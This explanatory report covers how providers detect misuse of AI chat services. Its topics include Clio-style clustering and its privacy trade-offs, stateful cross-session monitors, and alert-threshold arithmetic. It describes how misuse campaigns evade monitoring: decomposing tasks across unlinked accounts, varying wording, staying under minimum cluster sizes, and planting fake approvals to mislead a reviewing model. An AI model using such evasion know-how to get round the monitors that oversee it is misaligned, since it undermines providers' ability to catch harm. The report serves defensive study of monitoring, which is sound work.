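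Much of the detail is lost at the higher levels of the hierarchy. In an example from Anthropic, a WildChat user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The conversation's lowest-level cluster was about technical guidance on developing language models, but its top-level heading was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which could describe almost any conversation. Someone looking for misuse therefore has to search the lower levels, where there may be thousands of clusters.

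### A worked example

Suppose a provider sorts 100,000 conversations from one week into 1,000 clusters. One cluster, "Write letters from local residents opposing a wind farm", has 180 conversations from 160 accounts. The letters are polite and legal, so a per-request classifier is unlikely to flag them. But 144 of the 160 accounts are less than a week old, compared with 8% of accounts in the whole sample. If these accounts were typical, the provider would expect about 13 new ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

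An analyst reading 1,000 cluster names would probably skip this one. The provider should therefore rank the clusters by features such as the share of new accounts or growth since last week, and read the most unusual first.

The letters could still be genuine. A residents' group might have emailed its members a link to the chatbot, and many might have opened accounts that evening. The analyst would check whether the accounts shared internet addresses or payment methods, and whether the requests arrived at regular intervals through the night. If so, somebody is probably faking public opposition.

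Leaving out proper nouns makes this harder. If the summaries omit the wind farm's name, letters about one site will be mixed with letters about all the others, and an analyst will have to open some conversations to learn that most were about the same place.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarized and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar number of conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's reluctance to handle such material, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between the topics.

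This test was fairly easy because Clio had the list of correct topics for the final step and the average topic had nearly 1,000 conversations. It therefore did not show whether Clio could find a rare topic that nobody had listed. When Anthropic let Clio choose its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

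Anthropic's staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. The main errors were in long conversations about several topics, where Claude sometimes left out some of the requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones, which is the right bias for finding misuse. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their clusters.

For the privacy test, Claude graded text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A grade of 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, was acceptable. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of their summaries. No cluster description scored below 4. Anthropic also tested the grader on 1,237 examples, and it graded 98% of them correctly. But those examples contained invented private details and weren't written to fool the grader.

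Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for reading and summarizing them. At that price, processing a million conversations a day would cost a provider about $490 a day. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per conversation. An agent's session can be far longer, and at 100,000 tokens per session, the cost would be about 50 times higher.

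### What Anthropic's safety team found

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check for private information, and it can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but this applies only to aggregate analysis.

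Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated accounts. The spam network of September 2024 appeared as a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one such conversation, but it banned these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also flagged several accounts with heavy traffic that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them. Some operations had varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their conversations because the meaning was similar.

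These are real successes, but Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it banned or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless. Without the second figure, nobody outside the company can estimate Clio's precision.

Another use of Clio was to watch for unforeseen problems around launches and elections. In the months before the 2024 US elections, a small version of Claude picked out conversations with any connection to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Screening makes a rare subject easier to study. If 1% of conversations concern an election, a screened sample of 100,000 contains as many election conversations as an unscreened sample of 10 million.

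Many of the election clusters were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, read some conversations and, in some cases, remove accounts. But most of the activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. So the election work is good evidence that clustering can find prohibited activity, but weaker evidence that it can find misuse that nobody had thought of. Anthropic similarly had Claude identify conversations from the launch of computer use in which it had operated a computer, then clustered them. Anthropic says the results helped it refine its safety measures and act against some accounts.

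The third use was to check the existing classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and Anthropic compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Anthropic found the mistakes about résumés, game statistics and translations this way. The classifiers also flagged too many conversations about choosing profile pictures. But they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

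Comparing whole clusters helps developers find systematic errors to fix, such as wrongly flagged résumés, that would look random in single conversations. The main weakness is that Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as correct. The ratings agreed well with human ratings of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the classifiers are also versions of Claude, so the comparison won't reveal any mistakes they share with the model that rates the conversations.

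### Choosing the number of clusters

If there are too few clusters, a small operation can end up inside a large cluster. K-means is designed to minimize the sum of squared distances between embeddings and their cluster centres. Suppose 40 conversations from one operation are all at distance 1 from the centre of a large cluster. Giving them their own centre would reduce the sum by about 40. If splitting a different cluster of 2,000 conversations would reduce their average squared distance by 0.05, the sum would fall by 100. The algorithm therefore does better by splitting that cluster and leaving the operation where it is.

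The cluster's name won't reveal the operation either. If the operation's 40 conversations are in a cluster of 1,000, about two of the 50 random summaries given to the model that names the cluster will come from the operation, and there is a 13% chance that none will. In a cluster of 100, about 20 would.

Too many clusters can also hide misuse. If the same sample has 10,000 clusters of ten conversations each, the operation may be spread over four or five of them, none large enough to attract attention. A provider can reduce both problems by running the analysis with several values of *k*. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the sample but keeps the values secret, because publishing them would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

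### Choosing what to describe

The facet determines which conversations look alike. Distillation prompts on law, medicine and programming would end up in different clusters if Claude described only the subject of each request, but they might end up together if it described how the user had written the prompt. A provider should therefore cluster the same sample by more than one facet, although each extra facet adds to the cost.

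A badly worded question can lead Claude to report misuse that isn't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Cluster names can exaggerate too, partly because Clio's prompts favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior. For example, legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". Exaggerated names waste some of a safety team's time, but the team can correct the mistake by opening the conversations, which a researcher who sees only the names can't do.

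Clio also puts each conversation in one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for a cake recipe, a cover letter and help with a phishing email in one conversation, Clio may not group it with other conversations about phishing.

### Choosing the sample

A low sampling rate can hide an operation before clustering starts. If the provider samples 10% of conversations and hides clusters with fewer than 50, an operation needs about 500 conversations to have an even chance of appearing as its own cluster.

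The sampling method also affects which misuse is likely to be found. Anthropic sometimes samples conversations directly, which gives long and short ones the same chance of being selected, and sometimes samples Claude's replies and keeps one per conversation. With the second method, at a low sampling rate, a conversation with 200 replies is about 200 times as likely to appear as a conversation with one. That would suit a search for misbehaving agents, but it would underrepresent a spam network that sends a single request per conversation.

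Two clustering runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that seems new this week may only be a different way of dividing the same conversations. To measure growth, the provider can keep last week's cluster centres and assign this week's conversations to them. Conversations far from all the old centres are the most likely to be something new, and the provider can cluster these separately.

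### When protecting privacy hides misuse

A minimum cluster size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide rare misuse. If the minimum is 50 conversations, an operation with 40 won't appear in the results unless it becomes part of a larger cluster. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a released cluster may combine unrelated activities.

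In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested whether descriptions of conversation clusters reveal identifying text. He created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying text in many of them. When the descriptions quoted conversations directly, they revealed planted text from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained it. With a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter that removed such text, they revealed none. The filter's success isn't surprising, because Mehta wrote it to recognize the kinds of text he had planted.

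But the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 hidden clusters contained only about 7% of the planted text, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. Hiding them hardly affects a study of what most people do with a model, but it seriously weakens a search for rare misuse, which would probably be in those clusters.

Anthropic applies the minimum for research and switches it off for safety work. This is reasonable, because a few members of the safety team are already authorized to read flagged conversations. Outside researchers still can't rule out small-scale misuse from the clusters they receive. Even without the minimum, a single extremely dangerous conversation doesn't form a cluster, and Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding it.

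### Later systems

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups asked how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves, but some clusters still revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic routinely passes such clusters to its safety team.

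*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) compares Clio with systems that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built for studying conversations in bulk. Microsoft's system, which it used to study health questions, is the most similar to Clio. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into predefined categories, up to 333 per classifier, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed categories make it easier to compare one month with the next, but they can't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody listed.

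Other developers can build something like Clio because Anthropic published Clio's prompts and many of its settings. Annamalai and colleagues built a local version that ran on Claude and on the open model families Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA.

*Urania* (2025) introduced a version with a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. If D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ by only one, then for any set of possible results S:

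P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, adding one conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. Urania achieves this by adding random noise. According to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a later method, Urania extracts keywords from each conversation, adds noise to each cluster's keyword counts, and uses the noisy counts to choose which keywords to release.

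Differential privacy conflicts with finding rare misuse. A search can find one extreme conversation only if that conversation changes the result, and differential privacy limits how much it can. A campaign of 40 conversations can have a much larger effect, together changing the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^(40ε), ignoring δ. But one person's 40 conversations about a divorce can change it just as much, which weakens that person's privacy. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania's guarantee covers individual conversations rather than users.

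Google has since applied Urania to requests for images from its Nano Banana model. Its account of that work, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), says evaluators preferred Urania's cluster summaries to ones made without the guarantee. But Annamalai and colleagues say Urania loses a lot of useful information, including coverage of topics, even with weak privacy settings. Both may be right, because someone comparing two summaries wouldn't notice that a topic was missing altogether. Missing topics matter more than the quality of the summaries when the aim is to find misuse.

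### Whether outsiders have confirmed the privacy claims

One outside test of Clio's privacy took place for the 2026 pilot. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the clusters it was about to publish and a description of the risks it wanted to prevent. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It could not identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had survived in the cluster's description. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will also hide more small-scale misuse from outside researchers.

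Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who knows something about a person and can add conversations to the data that Clio analyzes. They ran their local version of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations mixed with artificial medical ones. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker correctly named the disease in 39% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models, compared with 22% when guessing from those facts alone. An attacker who answered only when confident did so in 17% of cases and was always right. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, that attacker answered in only 2% of cases but was still always right. The automated privacy check rejected none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a disease.

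Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the sampling period or the researchers' questions in advance, and the added conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that malicious groups already send Claude huge numbers of requests. The distillation campaigns support the second point, though sending many requests is easier than getting enough of them into a particular sample.

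The two results are compatible, because the Imperial team examined finished clusters and did not try adding conversations. The team's audit is good evidence that the published clusters don't identify people by accident. Clio's protection against a deliberate attack depends mainly on random sampling and human reviewers, because the automated check failed.

The attack also matters for detecting misuse because it worked partly by influencing how the model summarized conversations. People could try to hide their own misuse in the same way, without knowing anything about other users. A provider can make this harder by also clustering embeddings of the original text and by checking whether the summaries agree with a separate classifier. It should also investigate any conversation that contains instructions for the summarizing model, since ordinary users have little reason to write them.

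## Linking suspicious activity across accounts as it happens

A provider that clusters last week's conversations may find an operation only after it has finished. To interrupt an ongoing operation, a monitor has to link related requests as they arrive, even from accounts with nothing visible in common. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a detailed design for such a monitor, aimed at distributed misuse.

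### Why a classifier misses it and clustering finds it late

Suppose an AI service receives 10,000 requests a day to check whether a list of passwords still works, and ten of them come from criminals who have divided a break-in among several accounts. If those ten use the same wording as the rest, a per-request classifier gives them the same scores, so the service has to refuse all 10,000 or let the ten through.

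Real campaigns are rarely so well disguised, and each request is another chance to detect them. If a classifier independently has a 7% chance of flagging each of 20 requests, it flags at least one with probability 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. So a per-request classifier may still catch part of a campaign it can't recognise as a whole. But a per-request monitor caught the attacks that Brown and colleagues staged on computer-security exercises only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

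A system such as Clio can bring the parts together, but only afterwards. If it runs once a night and operations start at random times, it processes an operation's first request after an average delay of 12 hours, and then somebody has to read the results. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Late discovery is still useful because the provider can close the accounts and look for others like them, as Anthropic could after linking separate sessions in the espionage case it disclosed in November 2025.

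### The monitor step by step

The monitor works on contexts. A context is a request together with the conversation before it. For each new one, the monitor does the following:

1. **Score.** A per-request monitor, in this case OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini, rates how suspicious the context is from 0 to 1. A high enough score leads to an immediate refusal.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the context into an embedding.
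3. **Match.** The software compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the context joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly towards it. Otherwise the context opens a new cluster.
4. **Store.** The cluster keeps its suspicious contexts and their scores, with the highest first and exact duplicates removed.
5. **Add up.** The software adds the *k* highest scores in the cluster. The cluster qualifies for review if the total exceeds a threshold and at least *k* earlier contexts exceed a minimum score.
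6. **Review.** If the cluster qualifies, or if the new context is suspicious but not enough for an immediate refusal, a language model reads it alongside the most suspicious contexts in the cluster. The model then allows or refuses the new request. All other requests go ahead without this review.

The minimum score in step 5 stops one very suspicious context from triggering a review of everything near it. In step 6, the reviewing model must first decide whether the evidence comes from one session or several. It is instructed to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions a vulnerability or a security competition.

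A reviewing model may work more reliably from a short selection of messages than from the full log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested both approaches with Claude models. When the model received the full log in order, its recall fell by roughly half from attacks diluted with other material to attacks rewritten to be visible only across sessions. The logs fitted easily within the model's context window, so a lack of room doesn't explain the drop. Recall held up on both sets when only the 50 most telling messages were kept. Each set has just 54 scenarios, so the results support using a short list more strongly than they support any particular length.

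### Three requests from three accounts

In this invented example, a context joins a cluster if its similarity to the centre is at least 0.75. A single score of 0.7 leads to a review, and 0.9 to an immediate refusal. A cluster qualifies for review when its three highest scores total more than 1.2 and each exceeds 0.3. For simplicity, the new context counts towards the three.

| Account | Request to an agent | Score | Similarity to nearest centre | Cluster total | Result |
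|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the computers on a hospital's network | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.35 | Opens a cluster; allowed |
| B | Check which of these staff passwords still work | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Joins the cluster; allowed |
| C | Copy the patient database to an outside server | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.35 | Joins the cluster; reviewed |

None of these scores would have triggered a review by itself. When account C's request pushes the total past 1.2, the language model reads all three contexts, finds that they concern the same hospital, and refuses the request. Accounts A and B have already received their answers, and the monitor evaluates only the newest request, so the provider still has to investigate those accounts separately.

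The requests could instead have come from administrators at three different hospitals who were checking their own networks and moving a database to a new host. The scores, similarities and total could still be the same, so telling these cases apart depends on how the language model interprets the text.

### What the comparisons cost

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as:

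T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

The O(1) term is for the per-request score, which takes an amount of computation that doesn't depend on how much the provider has stored. The embedding has *d* numbers and there are *M* clusters, so comparing the embedding with every cluster's centre takes about *dM* multiplications, and sorting the results takes about *M* log *M* steps. *C* is the computation needed for a review by the language model, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise.

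Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 stored contexts in 5,000 clusters. Checking a new request against the cluster centres takes 5,000 comparisons, while checking it against every context takes a million. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, that is 5 million multiplications instead of a billion. Clustering everything again for each request would take far more computation, since a million contexts form about 500 billion pairs.

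This saving may not be essential with modern hardware. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares each request with every stored one. At 1,000 requests a second, increasing the store from 1 million to 6 million requests hardly changed its response times. At 7 million, it ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds. A provider that keeps a few million recent contexts could therefore search them all. Clusters would still be useful for adding up weak evidence.

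The reviews account for more of the cost and delay. If 1% of 10 million daily requests go to review, the language model must read 100,000 sets of contexts a day. Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of requests took barely longer than with the per-request monitor alone, while the slowest 1% had to wait for a review.

### How many attacks it caught

Brown and colleagues tested the stateful monitor on 50 staged attacks. They mixed the attacks' contexts at random into harmless sessions from public collections, in which agents fixed software, used a command line, served customers or navigated websites. There were either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated the test five times with new harmless samples and compared the stateful monitor with a per-request monitor that used the same model. The last two rows of the table show looser settings.

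| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Per-request | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-request | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Per-request | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor was better at both ratios, most clearly in the last two rows. To catch the same share of campaigns, the per-request monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations. It still caught more than half the campaigns at every setting in the table. Both monitors had many chances to catch a campaign, because refusing one harmful request counted as a catch.

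Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 1.47%, would be hard to accept, because each wrongful refusal would interrupt somebody's work. One stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At that rate, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. A provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them.

Storing evidence also led to earlier detection. At the setting that caught 85.0% of campaigns, attackers completed 25.4 harmful turns before a flag, compared with 37.2 for a per-request monitor that caught 68.3%. Both turn counts appear to be 99th percentiles, so most campaigns would have ended sooner. But missed campaigns count at their full length, so the roughly 30% difference partly reflects which campaigns each monitor missed.

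### Why more harmless traffic makes it worse

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table shows that the task gets harder. At 10 to 1, the stateful monitor could catch 87.2% of campaigns while refusing 3.09% of harmless conversations, and at 100 to 1, it caught 85.0% while refusing 4.30%. The table doesn't directly show the advantage narrowing, because the settings at the two ratios refuse different shares of harmless conversations.

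One likely reason is that harmless contexts also add to a cluster's total. Suppose the provider reviews any cluster with at least three contexts that score above 0.3, and 1% of harmless contexts score that high. The chance of a review is then 0.3% for a cluster of 30 harmless contexts and 58% for a cluster of 300. The provider can require more evidence before a review, but then it will miss small campaigns. It can also make the clusters narrower, but this will split some campaigns across clusters.

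The kind of harmless traffic may matter more than the amount. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small embedding model to place parts of the same task close together, even when their subjects differ. For example, a question about ticket security features and one about photographs for online listings might both help someone sell fake concert tickets. To test the model, they gave it one part of a task and measured how often its closest match was another part of that task.

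With 50,000 real WildChat queries in the background, the closest match was correct 95.7% of the time. Adding the parts of 24 other tasks reduced this to 91.0%, and adding five look-alike queries from other tasks for each part reduced it to 77.2%. The look-alikes reduced accuracy most for harmful tasks, where accuracy matters most. With both kinds of interference, the five embedding models tested were right for 51–62% of the parts of harmful tasks, compared with 88–96% for harmless ones. A provider with many security firms among its customers therefore has a harder problem than one with the same volume of recipe requests.

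### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues used the results to fix two faults.

One problem was that differences in vocabulary could send related requests to neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review. The final version therefore compares each request with evidence from several nearby clusters. This should catch more campaigns, but it also compares each innocent request with a larger number of suspicious ones.

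Ambiguous examples also stayed in clusters too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious contexts. Neither change makes old examples expire, so a provider would probably also want a time limit. But a time limit would help patient attackers, for the same reason a short retention period does.

The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks. People who found a promising jailbreak tried variants of it in new sessions, sometimes under new user IDs, and the variants ended up in the same clusters. As related text from other sessions accumulated, the monitor became more likely to flag a request. Additional text from the same conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

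The reviewing model was a possible weak point because it reads text that attackers have written. In 644 sessions, participants planted text to mislead it, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of those sessions, or 82%. That is a good result for a model reading hostile text, but a provider shouldn't ignore the missed sessions. Six people working on the same exercises probably resemble one another more than unrelated criminals do, which favors a monitor that relies on resemblance.

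### What counted as misuse

All the attacks concerned computer security, so the results don't show how the monitor would handle fraud, influence campaigns or biology. The parts of a cyberattack may share file names, commands or a target, but the parts of an influence campaign might share only the opinion they promote, which many honest people also hold.

The policy was also specific to the test. It forbade exercises from security competitions and allowed ordinary software engineering and defensive security work. Brown and colleagues say they are not arguing that a provider should refuse competition exercises. They needed a clear rule for deciding which requests were harmful, and this one was reasonable for that purpose.

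But the rule probably made the monitor's task easier. Most of the harmless sessions involved fixing software or using websites, so the monitor mostly had to distinguish security exercises from other work. It rarely had to tell a break-in from an authorised test, which a real provider must do.

### Guilt by association

People can end up in a suspicious cluster by asking about a popular subject. When a serious flaw in widely used software becomes public, thousands of administrators may ask on the same day how to find vulnerable machines, check whether someone could exploit the flaw, and fix it. If many of these requests score 0.3 or 0.4, their cluster will qualify for review within minutes. Every request that joins it after that has to wait for the language model, which may refuse some of them.

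The reviewing model's instructions add to the risk by classing repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, when any popular activity also repeats across sessions. The instructions do include the caveats that the test's policy can block legitimate defensive work and that false positives can cause harm.

Wrongly refusing a user because of other people's requests is harder on that user than an ordinary false positive. Someone whose own wording triggered a refusal can rephrase the request or explain it, but this user doesn't know what the evidence is, and the provider can't show it to them without revealing other customers' conversations.

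A provider can reduce the risk by requiring the contexts to share something more specific than a subject, such as the same target, an unusual template or a payment method. The three hospital administrators would have shared none of these. The provider can also account for the cluster's size, since 30 suspicious contexts out of 40 mean more than 30 out of 10,000, even though the sum of the highest scores is the same. Finally, it can keep the consequences small. A refusal based mainly on other people's requests should not count towards banning the account.

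TwinGate has a different protection, which uses two embedding models. One is trained to bring together parts of the same harmful goal, and the other represents the ordinary meaning of the text. If a new request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict without further checks. A common harmless question that the monitor has allowed once will therefore usually stay allowed. But if the monitor wrongly refuses the first person who asks a question, it will also refuse everyone who asks it later.

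In its own tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks while refusing fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It used no account data, had no language model reviewing the evidence, and handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors. TwinGate was tested on short questions instead of agent sessions, so its figures, which look much better than those of Brown and colleagues, aren't comparable with them.

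They may not carry over to other traffic either. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of both monitors on programming tasks. The monitors blocked virtually nothing when false refusals had to stay below 1% for look-alike requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. The tasks were synthetic, but the result suggests that a monitor needs evidence of which accounts belong together and must also interpret their requests well.

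### Adding up evidence by account

If a provider knows which requests come from the same person, it can judge that person by their own requests alone. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a monitor that keeps a checklist for each user ID. Experts list the components that a particular harm requires. For phishing, these might be a fake login page, an email template and instructions for putting the page online. After each session, a language model ticks off the components that the AI's outputs have supplied. Repeated components count once, and the monitor flags a user who has collected a set fraction of the list.

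In a test with 336 scenarios, this method had a recall of 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A third monitor, which read only the 20 most suspicious messages across all of a user's sessions, reached 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and only a little from the checklist. The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, so the small difference between this method and the third monitor might not hold for other kinds.

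A checklist lets an investigator see why the monitor flagged someone, but it can't detect a harm that no expert has broken down into parts. The ticks also never expire in this design, so a web developer who builds login pages and writes automated emails might tick most of the phishing checklist over a few years of honest work.

The checklist also fails if an attacker uses several accounts that the provider can't connect. The monitor in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper led by Brown, has the same weakness because it follows individual users. The paper points out that opening accounts takes money and effort, and suggests that providers make this harder with stronger checks on identity or payment. If the checks limited an attacker to three accounts instead of 30, a task split into 30 parts would put ten parts in each account instead of one,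 giving a monitor for individual accounts much more evidence. The checks would also burden honest customers, some of whom have good reasons not to identify themselves.

### What providers say they run

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring across requests, but neither description closely matches Brown and colleagues' design. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may reveal a campaign before it ends, but it scans records after the customer has received the answers, so it can't hold back the answer that completes the harmful task. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is also meant to catch coordination between accounts.

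Under both systems, customers may hold their own records, which makes accounts harder to link. A provider that ran a separate copy of a monitor like Brown's for each customer could link activity across one company's employees or API keys, but a campaign using keys stolen from several companies would look like a few odd requests at each. To connect those requests, the provider would need to pool at least the embeddings and scores from all its customers, and some would object.

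## Setting alert thresholds and measuring what is caught

Monitors usually produce a score, whatever method they use, and the provider has to decide how high the score must be before someone investigates. Because misuse is rare, even a good monitor can produce far more false alarms than real detections if the threshold is too low.

### Why most alerts are false

If a provider handles 50 million sessions a day and one in a million involves misuse, there are 50 real cases a day. A monitor with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 40 of them, along with 50,000 harmless sessions. About one alert in 1,250 would be real, a precision of 0.08%.

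If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Perfect recall would catch only ten more real cases a day, and there would still be 50,000 false alerts. For real and false alerts to be equally common, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 1,250, to about 0.8 in a million.

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is only 0.1%, when what it looks for is rare. Most people expect such a monitor to be right nearly every time because they ignore that rarity, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security, using the example of a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every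 intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would respond to alarms that were so often false.

Detectors have not improved as much as this requires. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around one in 100, and that rates as low as one in 1,000 were rare. Monitors of AI use have similar rates, such as 1.47% for Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor.

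One user may trigger many alerts, so there can be less work than the number of alerts suggests. If the 50,000 false alerts come from 5,000 accounts, and staff review accounts instead of sessions, they have a tenth as many cases. But 5,000 innocent accounts a day is still too many for most teams to review.

### Combining weak signs

A provider can improve precision by requiring several kinds of evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds. The likelihood ratio of a sign is the number of times more common it is in misuse than in harmless use, and:

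odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The monitor above flags 80% of misuse and 0.1% of harmless use, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 800. It raises the odds of misuse from one in a million to 800 in a million, or one to 1,250, as before.

If signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Six such signs, each ten times as likely under misuse as under normal use, have a combined ratio of 10⁶, which raises odds of one in a million to even odds. One sign alone would raise them only to one in 100,000.

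Even odds that an alert is real don't guarantee that the provider will catch much misuse. If each sign appears in 90% of misuse and 9% of harmless use, all six appear in about 53% of misuse, and the provider gets about 27 real alerts and 27 false ones a day. If each appears in 50% of misuse and 5% of harmless use, each sign is still ten times as common in misuse, but all six appear in less than 2% of misuse, and the provider gets less than one real alert a day. The provider should therefore add up the evidence for each session, including evidence from missing signs, instead of requiring every sign. In the second example, a missing sign roughly halves the odds of misuse, because 50% of misuse lacks it, compared with 95% of harmless use.

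Real signs are seldom independent. An employee who flies to Singapore on business will connect from a new country, through a new network and at unusual hours. The trip causes all three signs, so once the provider has seen the new country, the other two add little evidence that the account was stolen. Each might only double the odds of misuse instead of multiplying them by ten. Two such groups of three signs would then have a combined likelihood ratio of (10 × 2 × 2)², or 1,600, instead of a million. The odds of misuse would be one to 625, but a provider that assumed independence would think they were even.

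A provider can measure this error for harmless use. Almost all of its traffic is harmless, so it can directly count how often the whole combination occurs in a month of records. The same figure is much harder to get for misuse, because a provider may have only a few dozen confirmed cases, and those are only the ones its existing monitors could find.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alerts but also misses more misuse. The table shows invented figures for the same provider at four settings.

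| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Real cases flagged per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Strict | 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |
| Medium | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| Loose | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 50,000 | 0.08% |

The number of reviewers limits how loose the threshold can be. If the provider has 15 people who can each handle 40 alerts a day, it can review 600 a day, so it needs the strict setting, which produces 520. If it chose the loose setting to avoid missing anything, and its staff reviewed 600 of the alerts at random each day, they would find about one real case every two days, compared with 20 a day at the strict setting. They could avoid this by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, but that would amount to using the strict threshold.

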